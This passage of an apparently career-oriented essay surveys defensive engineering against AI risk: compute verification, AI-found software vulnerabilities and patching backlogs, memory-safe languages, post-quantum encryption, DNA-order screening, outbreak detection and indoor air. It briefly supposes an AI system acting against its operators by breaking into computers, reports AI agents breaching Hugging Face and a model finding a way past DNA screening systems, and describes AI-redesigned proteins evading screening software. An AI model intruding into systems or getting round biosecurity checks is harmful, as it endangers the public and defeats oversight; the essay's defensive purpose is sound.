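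The usual reason given for building tools to verify a treaty that may never exist is that leaders won't commit to a limit they can't check. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, negotiators once sought a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification. Amodo's Tom Milton also warned that a deal could come before the hardware to check it is ready.

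Some people in the industry make the same argument. According to Amodo Design's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo works on such tools, so it has an interest in promoting them. As with nuclear inspections, better instruments can't help if a government refuses to admit inspectors. A serious limit on training probably requires these tools, but there is little evidence that having them makes governments want a limit.

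The work could be useful even without a treaty. Ansari found that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for how much compute they used, with no independent technical way to check them. A regulator in Brussels has legal power over the companies it inspects and doesn't have to defend its equipment against a hostile army's engineers, so a much simpler gateway might be enough.

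## Repairing the software and encryption that society depends on

Controls on chips don't stop an attacker who already has a capable model. Both that attacker and an AI system acting against its operators still need a way into someone's computers, and flaws in widely used software often provide one. Software maintainers and cryptographers can remove these flaws. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the breach took hours, while a person would probably have needed weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Carrier Management (2026).

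### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner doesn't want. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found one in wolfSSL, a free encryption library that many small devices use. There are five steps between a flaw like this and a safe device:

1. Someone finds the flaw and shows that it is real. Mythos Preview built an attack that forges certificates, the digital documents with which a website proves its identity. A criminal could have used it to host a convincing copy of a bank's site, as Anthropic explained in May.
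2. The finder tells the maintainers privately. They reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. The flaw may also get a public identifier called a CVE, in this case CVE-2026-5194.
3. A maintainer changes the code, and someone checks that the change removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
4. The project releases the new version. Attackers can now compare it with the old one to work out what was wrong.
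5. Users install it. If a router contains the library, its manufacturer has to issue an update of its own, and the router's owner has to install that.

AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities much more than the steps that follow. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But a person still has to decide whether each report is right and whether the proposed fix is safe.

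Suppose a volunteer project can check ten reports a week and AI tools start sending it 30 a week. After ten weeks it would have 200 unread reports, and a new one would wait 20 weeks. A better flaw-finding model would only make the queue longer. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reached the same conclusion about verifying, coordinating and patching, though the forecast in its title proved far too low.

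The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data for a wide range of other software, have had this problem. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to be made publicly, so that more people can help check and fix them.

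Maintainers will soon have less time too. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw it has reported, and 45 days for other flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it. The shorter wait makes sense if attackers are searching too, but a project with a 20-week queue can't meet a 30-day deadline. Anthropic says it will agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, and include a fix where it can.

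### The 2026 numbers

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs, or publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities, for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that issue CVEs have been clearing backlogs and that there is more software.

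Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the year's flaws, or about 1.4%. VulnCheck says this share has stayed steady, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubles when the total doubles. Other counts show smaller increases. Cisco's Talos unit found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

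The percentage of published flaws that are exploited is only a rough guide. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number of published flaws even if attacks don't change, so the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not calculate the percentage. But every count of exploited flaws is rising, and that matters more to potential victims than the percentage.

Attackers also seem to be exploiting vulnerabilities faster, though security companies measure this so differently that their figures can't be combined. The security company VulnCheck reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, another security company, reports an average that fell from 72 hours to 24.

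A rich company like Microsoft can fix AI-found flaws in large numbers. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, exceeding its previous record for a whole year, 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month. When Microsoft released the October and November fixes, attackers were using only one flaw from each batch.

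Those fixes created work for Microsoft's customers. Corporate security teams often test updates before installing them, in case one breaks other software, and they can't test 1,400 as carefully as 100. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to prioritise flaws based on whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could fully automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to install fixes for the most urgent flaws. An engineer who keeps an accurate list of a hospital's internet-facing machines may therefore do more for its security than one who finds another flaw.

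### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners got access to Mythos Preview and had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Meanwhile, Anthropic scanned open-source software itself and paid six outside security firms to check the results. In October it merged Glasswing and another programme into one with three levels of access.

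On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported. To speed up the process, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

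VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical, saying the results look like "a staggering failure". Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between September and November. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed 4.3% of the 5,083 findings.

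This probably understates progress. Anthropic's total of 629 includes every reported flaw with a released fix, even if the maintainers never answered the report, which raises the share to 12.4%. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. Many reports were recent, since Anthropic had reported only about 2,300 findings by early September. Some were wrong or trivial, so nobody will fix them. Of 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's new scanning service, the project rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

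The same figures show how slow repair is. As of May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). They have since fixed about 100 more a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to work through the remaining reports, and Anthropic would still have tens of thousands of candidates to check. Users must also install a released fix before it protects anyone.

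VulnCheck is therefore right that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. Its argument that the danger has been exaggerated is weaker. It found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs it traced to Anthropic, but that number would also be low if maintainers were fixing flaws before attackers found them, which is the purpose of the project. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people interpret the numbers.

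Checking findings more carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project also searches with AI, but it double-checks every finding and sends a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and 80% of those flaws now have fixes. The sample is small and the figures come from Cornelißen, who runs the project, but they suggest that companies could get more flaws fixed by paying for reviewers than by running more scans.

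### Languages that prevent memory errors

About two-thirds of the numbered flaws that Anthropic has published in detail are memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of the memory it set aside, or keep using memory it has released, and an attacker can exploit either mistake to run their own code. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a program, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and the finished program stops if it tries to read or write past the end of a list.

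Google's Android team has the best long-term results. It left most of its old code alone and wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of the older C and C++ code, and a single near miss in roughly five million lines of Rust. The comparison isn't perfect because people have had longer to find flaws in the old code, but that can hardly explain a more than thousandfold difference.

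Android's strategy relied partly on old code becoming safer as people found and fixed its flaws. AI models are now finding many flaws that people had missed in old code, which strengthens the case for rewriting the parts that handle data from untrusted sources, such as code that opens images or reads network messages. Engineers doing this have to reproduce the old program's behaviour exactly, including quirks that other software relies on.

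Rust does not prevent every memory error, because programmers can switch off some checks where they need direct control of the hardware. Anthropic's list includes a serious memory error in Firecracker, which Amazon wrote in Rust. Rust also wouldn't have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, which was a mistake in checking certificates.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification could have ruled out the wolfSSL flaw by proving that the program accepts only valid certificates. RAND wants formal verification for small parts of its data centre design.

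There is good evidence that machine-checked proofs reduce bugs in software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed random programs to compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no case in which the proven stages produced a wrong program.

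The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labor it takes. Klein and colleagues' *seL4* (2009) reports that proving the core of a small operating system correct took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 90,000 person-years. AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the work required should fall sharply, and engineers could spend more time deciding what to prove.

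Those decisions can also be wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproven code around the verified parts. A proof that a program accepts only valid certificates is useless if its author defined "valid" incorrectly, so the definition needs a reviewer who understands both the mathematics and how people use the software.

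### Automatic repair

Most existing software will never be proven correct or rewritten, so it will keep needing repairs. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether machines could make these repairs. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the programs and checked whether each fix removed the flaw without breaking the program.

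In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, or 80%. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied fixes for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's systems should do better.

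The contest's judges could test fixes automatically, but the contest left out the slowest part of the work, which is review by maintainers. A maintainer has to look after a change for years and may reject one that passes every test because it makes the program harder to understand. Automatic repair will therefore save the most time in projects with thorough tests. Writing those tests is dull work that many volunteer projects have put off, and engineers can do it without knowing anything about AI.

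### Moving to new encryption

Even bug-free encryption software can fail if someone finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problem it relies on. A large quantum computer could break the methods that most websites, banks and phones have used for decades to agree on secret keys and sign software. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. Suppose medical records have to stay secret for 25 years and a hospital needs seven years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends with the old method must stay secret until 32 years from now, so the hospital is already late if a quantum computer that can break that method arrives before then.

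In August 2024 NIST published replacements for encryption and signature methods that future quantum computers could break, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Installing them is mostly engineering work. A team first has to find every place where its systems use the old methods, including code libraries, staff badges and the chips that check a device's software when it starts. It then ranks those places by how long the data must stay secret and how long the equipment will last. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations in 2025 to finish the inventory by 2028, the most urgent replacements by 2031 and everything by 2035.

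Key agreement has been easier to replace than signatures, because a few companies make most browsers and update them automatically. By October 2025, more than half of the human traffic to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, used quantum-resistant key agreement, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, but one version of ML-DSA takes 3,309, which may not fit into the messages or memory of a smart card or an electricity meter. Some devices also have the old method permanently built into their hardware, so changing the method means replacing the device.

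On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use. These systems use lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions, and their security depends on how difficult it is to find certain points. The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the results, with machine-checked proofs, and that three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain problems on structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. As a rough illustration, a problem of size 1,000 might take 10³⁰ steps instead of 10³⁰¹, which is far fewer but still a very large number.

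The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue the move (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026).

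The British agency confirmed that the lattice papers were unrelated to unpublished discoveries about the older cryptography already in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch that same week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". An organisation that waits for the lattice question to be settled would therefore keep using methods that officials are now more worried about.

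Engineers can best respond by making encryption easy to replace again. Many systems run an old method and ML-KEM together so an attacker must break both, but a quantum computer that could break ML-KEM would probably break the old method too. NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, a signature method that doesn't use lattices, though its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes. If a system's designers leave enough room and let administrators change the method through a software update, the next discovery need not lead to another ten-year project.

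### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, use restricted models before attackers have anything as good, and fix a flaw once for all customers. The supply of old flaws is also limited, and Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through existing code. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

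Attackers can exploit a flaw in the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of software and quickly build attacks on flaws that already have fixes. If attackers need ten days to build an attack and a company takes 30 days to install updates, the company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, however quickly the software's maker found the flaw. If the company can then install updates in three days, the exposure falls to two days.

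Defenders therefore probably gain more than attackers in software that updates itself, such as browsers and phone operating systems, while attackers probably gain more in equipment that nobody updates. The rising counts of exploited flaws suggest that defenders are not yet winning overall, but they don't show how many attacks would have happened without the repairs. The balance could also change quickly as AI writes more code, which will contain new flaws unless the tools that check it improve.

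### Who needs to do this work

Much of this work will happen whether or not anyone worries about catastrophic AI risk. Microsoft has strong commercial reasons to fix Windows, banks have to protect their customers' money, and governments are pushing organisations to change their encryption. The field is also far better staffed than the protection of model weights. Another engineer on a large company's update team will probably make little difference to the worst outcomes.

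Repairs often go undone when the people who benefit don't pay for them. A library that thousands of companies use may depend on a few volunteers, and a manufacturer may earn nothing from updating a water pump it sold 12 years ago. Anthropic offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models, which helps them find and repair flaws but doesn't pay for the hours they spend checking reports. Someone with a grant or other income could check reports for a project that no company would hire them to support.

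Concern about AI risk could also change which software an engineer works on. Security companies work on the problems their customers worry about, which are mostly fraud and ransom demands. An engineer trying to prevent a catastrophe might instead secure power station controllers, software that many hospitals share, or libraries that many other programs use, and try to finish before attackers can download models as good as today's restricted ones. Nobody has measured how much more harm this would prevent, but engineers who already maintain such software would need little retraining.

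## Building defences against AI-assisted biological attack

Defences against disease, like software repairs, protect people whether or not the attacker had help from AI. If someone tried to use an AI model to start an outbreak, the harm would depend on whether a supplier refused to sell them DNA, how soon a laboratory noticed the infections, how clean the air was in schools and offices, and how many nurses had masks that fitted. Biologists and engineers can improve all of these defences without working on AI models.

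### How much AI adds to the danger

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, it reached the same view of Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), because Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold of replacing experts. Anthropic has some reason to play down the dangers of models it sells, so its judgement that they could help make known weapons is easier to trust than its judgement that they could not replace experts.

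Trials with people are less alarming. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that novices with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virus experiment as novices with only the internet. But laboratory work also takes practical skill. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks similar to those in virus research. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Across all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial probably understates how much AI can help today.

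People also disagree about who the likely attackers are. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public, in which people concealed which country they were in and asked Claude to help them enhance a pathogen or toxin, though asking for such help is far from having a weapon. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, worries more about secret state programmes and thinks that too much attention to software flaws could distract from them.

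AI companies can block dangerous requests, but strict filters also hinder medical research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring riskier subjects such as virology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a public model with biology safeguards and a less restricted version that vetted organisations can apply to use. These restrictions do not bind the developers of open-weight models, which are only months behind. People building defences outside the model therefore have to assume that some attackers will eventually get the help they want.

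### Screening DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene usually orders it from a company that makes DNA to specification and ships it within days. A careful supplier first uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and flag close matches. Staff then find out whether the customer has a good reason to want a flagged sequence, as vaccine researchers often do.

Many suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids still skip customer checks, and cost is a major reason, according to *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The article cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order. That is a small sum, but a supplier that pays it has to compete with others that don't. Software engineers can help by making the checks cheaper.

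Screening software is good at recognising dangerous sequences that nobody has altered. When NIST sent unlabelled test sequences to the makers of screening tools, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones and sorted more than 97% of all the sequences correctly (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*). Many of the remaining disagreements were about which sequences count as dangerous, since a dangerous virus also has harmless genes. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* reports that four screening systems agreed on more than 80% of 1.1 million sequences. Biologists then wrote common rules to settle the disputed cases. Writing such rules is slow and requires knowledge of individual genes, but every supplier can use them.

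### The 2025 study in *Science*

Screening software that looks for resemblance may miss a harmful protein if AI can change the protein's sequence without changing its function. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing this in 2023 and published the results with colleagues in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing about 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They ran the variants through screening software and made none of them in a laboratory.

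The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the tools, tried 10,000 variants of a toxin, and his software caught almost none. "That's the moment where my heart froze up," he said in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Beal and other developers then changed how their software recognises dangerous proteins, and suppliers installed the updates before the study came out.

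| What the researchers measured | Share of AI-redesigned variants flagged |
|---|---|
| One tool before the patches, all variants | About 23% |
| Average of the tools after the patches, all variants | 72% |
| Average of the tools after the patches, variants most likely to still work | 97% |

The first two figures come from Ticong and the last from the researchers' preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. The first row describes a single tool, so its difference from the second is not the average improvement. The 97% matters most for safety, because a variant that no longer works harms nobody. But the researchers relied on computer predictions of which variants would work, which could be wrong.

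Later evidence is fairly reassuring. Another team made harmless proteins with the same kind of AI design tools and found that the tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both keep working and get past the patched screening software. In July 2026 the original group published a harder test of four patched screening programs, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The group still expects this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Researchers have begun work on software that would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but none of it is ready for use.

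Much of the project involved getting competitors to cooperate without revealing their findings to attackers. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the group borrowed the procedures that computer emergency response teams use for software flaws. Developers fixed their tools before publishing, and a non-profit now decides who may see the sensitive data. A security engineer who has managed software flaw disclosures could bring useful experience to the next case.

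AI will probably reveal more ways past screening. The non-profit SecureBio tested an OpenAI model without its usual safeguards and reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model found a way past certain screening systems, though one that would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. To help screeners, Google DeepMind has developed a proof of concept for marking AI-designed proteins so that a supplier can recognise them, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes. The marks help only if developers of the design tools adopt them.

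### Making suppliers screen

Even good screening software only helps if DNA suppliers use it. On 5 November 2026, the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, federally funded life scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the screening tools and the suppliers by posing as an attacker.

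The policy also covers new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run a job unless an approved screening tool has authorised it. Firmware engineers will have to build this check and make it hard to remove, a problem similar to controlling what an AI chip may run.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's part depends on money that Congress may not provide. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also points out that the policy doesn't apply abroad or to the many synthesisers already in laboratories (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Foreign suppliers may still adopt American rules to keep American customers, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026).

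The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). If the two targets were met independently of each other, about 72% of suppliers would do both. An attacker could still try the others, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep it hard to find out which suppliers are lax.

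DNA suppliers screen orders every day, and researchers have measured how well screening recognises test sequences, but nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins.

### Noticing an outbreak early

If screening fails, or the pathogen never passed through a DNA supplier, the next chance to limit the harm is to detect the outbreak early. If infections double every four days, a warning 12 days sooner comes when there are an eighth as many infections.

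An ordinary laboratory test looks for one pathogen chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads genetic material from everything in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody expected. A technician collects sewage or swabs, a machine reads millions of fragments, and software compares them with known organisms. The software can also look for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week, as a spreading virus would.

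Sewage contains mostly bacteria, so a new virus is hard to find in it. If one genetic fragment in ten million came from the virus, a laboratory that read 100 million fragments would find about ten. If the virus were a hundred times rarer, the laboratory would have to read ten billion to find as many. Engineers who make sequencing cheaper or remove more of the bacteria beforehand therefore help laboratories give earlier warnings.

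Travellers' samples offer some of the best evidence that this can work. *Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance* (Wegrzyn et al., 2022) reports that volunteers' nasal swabs at four American airports revealed one new variant of the COVID-19 virus seven days before anyone else reported it in the country, and another 43 days before. The laboratories already knew the virus, though, and finding a completely new one is harder.

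Britain's sewage monitoring programme covers about 25 million people. According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), one sample can now be tested for many pathogens, and untargeted sequencing runs alongside the targeted tests. The targeted tests record only whether a pathogen is present, not whether it is increasing, and the agency still has to check how reliable the new data are. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* notes that untargeted sequencing remains small in scale, although some British doctors already use it for travellers who come home with a fever.

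During the 2026 World Cup, the company Biobot ran untargeted sequencing on American sewage. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that routine testing at the time was largely missing one of the biggest foodborne outbreaks in US history. Biobot sells wastewater testing, so it has an interest in pointing out what other methods miss.

Early-warning systems need laboratory automation engineers, biologists who can interpret odd results, and programmers. Jeff Kaufman was a software engineer at Google before joining what is now SecureBio Detection, an early-warning project he leads. In jefftk (2026), *Transcript*, he recalls first reading about the idea on an online forum and thinking it would be good if some people worked on it. Officials also have to act on warnings, and they will learn to wait if a system often raises false alarms.

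### Cleaning indoor air

Cleaning indoor air can slow the spread of an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. The concentration of germs in a room settles at a level that depends on how fast people breathe them out and how fast ventilation and filters remove them. If ventilation replaces the air once an hour, adding a filter that cleans three more roomfuls an hour makes removal four times as fast and cuts the concentration to a quarter.

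Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) tested portable air filters on a COVID-19 ward in a Cambridge hospital. They found the virus in the air on all five sampling days before switching the filters on, on none of the five days with the filters running, and on four of the five days after switching them off. Portable filters are cheap, but people turn off noisy ones. A mechanical engineer who designs a quieter fan may therefore do more good than one who improves the filter.

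Far-ultraviolet lamps kill germs in the air while people are in the room. Their light has a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, and the outermost layers of skin and the surface of the eye absorb most of it. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Five lamps cut the level of live bacteria by 98.4%, as much as 184 extra air changes an hour would have. Buonanno and colleagues (2024) measured a 99.8% fall in the level of a live mouse virus in a room where people were working.

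Neither experiment measured whether fewer people fell ill. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) did measure this in four Australian care homes, using an older kind of ultraviolet device. Respiratory infections were about 9% less frequent in the treated areas, but this difference could be due to chance. People also catch diseases in rooms without lamps, so treating a few rooms may make little difference. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce some ozone, and there is little data on long-term exposure. Lighting engineers could make the lamps cheaper and longer-lasting, and building engineers could run trials that cover nearly all the places where a group of people meet.

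### Reusable respirators

In a severe outbreak, hospitals, power stations and water companies could keep running only if their staff felt safe enough to come to work. Elastomeric respirators, which are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters, could help protect them. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask version cuts the wearer's exposure to a tenth, the same as a disposable N95.

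The main advantage of a reusable respirator is that it lasts. If ten million essential workers each used one disposable mask per shift for 120 shifts, they would need 1.2 billion masks. With reusable respirators, they would need ten million, plus spare filters. A Pennsylvania hospital network that switched to reusable respirators during the COVID-19 pandemic found that they cost at most a tenth as much per month as disinfecting and reusing disposables (Chalikonda et al., 2020).

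The evidence that respirators prevent infection in everyday use is weaker. Radonovich and colleagues (2019) compared N95s with ordinary medical masks among American clinic staff, who caught influenza in 8.2% of the seasons they were assigned N95s and 7.2% of the seasons they were assigned medical masks. But staff wore the masks only near patients and could catch influenza anywhere else. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who wear a respirator for a whole shift because their lives depend on it. Product designers could help by making masks that people can talk through and wear comfortably for eight hours, and manufacturing engineers could plan how to expand production within weeks.

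### Public health under another name

Most of this work would be worth doing even if AI had no effect on biology. 王 reports that Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness whether the next pandemic is natural or man-made. Someone could reasonably object that calling this work AI risk reduction just gives public health a fashionable label.

How much AI changes the priority of building these defences depends on how likely and how severe an AI-assisted attack would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year and that AI adds a 0.5% chance of a deliberate one. If both would do equal harm, AI makes a defence that works against either 25% more valuable. If the deliberate one would be ten times worse, the defence is 3.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI.

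Scharfman and Strahle (2026), writing for BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds people to do this work, argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI will give small groups access to capabilities that only states once had, and that engineered pathogens could be worse than natural ones. They add that AI models can improve faster than anyone can build physical defences, which is a reason to start building now. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for paying at least as much attention to how AI can expand the defences as to how it adds to the threat. AI may well speed up the design of vaccines and screening tools, but factories still have to make physical equipment such as respirators.

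AI risk also changes which defences deserve the most effort. DNA screening does almost nothing against natural outbreaks, so its value depends heavily on how many people might try to misuse biology and how much AI would help them. Someone worried about engineered pathogens has reason to prefer untargeted sequencing to tests for a list of known diseases, and respirators that work on the first day to a vaccine for an earlier virus. The case for clean indoor air depends least on AI, because if it turns out to prevent even a modest share of colds and influenza, schools and employers will have a reason to pay for it every winter.

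## Taking an engineering job at a frontier AI company

Unlike designing a better respirator, engineering at a frontier AI company often makes AI models more capable, even when its purpose is to make them safer. People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to take these jobs.

### How ordinary engineering speeds up AI

Suppose an engineer writes software that detects failing chips during a training run and restarts the work from the last saved copy of the model. Hardware in big AI data centres fails daily, so the software might save 5% of the chips' time (an assumed figure). On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that is like adding 5,000 more. The company could use the extra capacity to test its models for longer or to train a more capable one. Managers make that choice, and competition pushes them towards the more capable model.

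Chip design and data centre work raise the same problem. A chip designer can improve the isolation that protects model weights or make the chip faster, and a new chip often does both. Another 100 megawatts of power and cooling makes room for tens of thousands more AI chips, whatever the owner uses them for. 80,000 Hours has the same worry about jobs at cloud providers as about jobs at chip companies.

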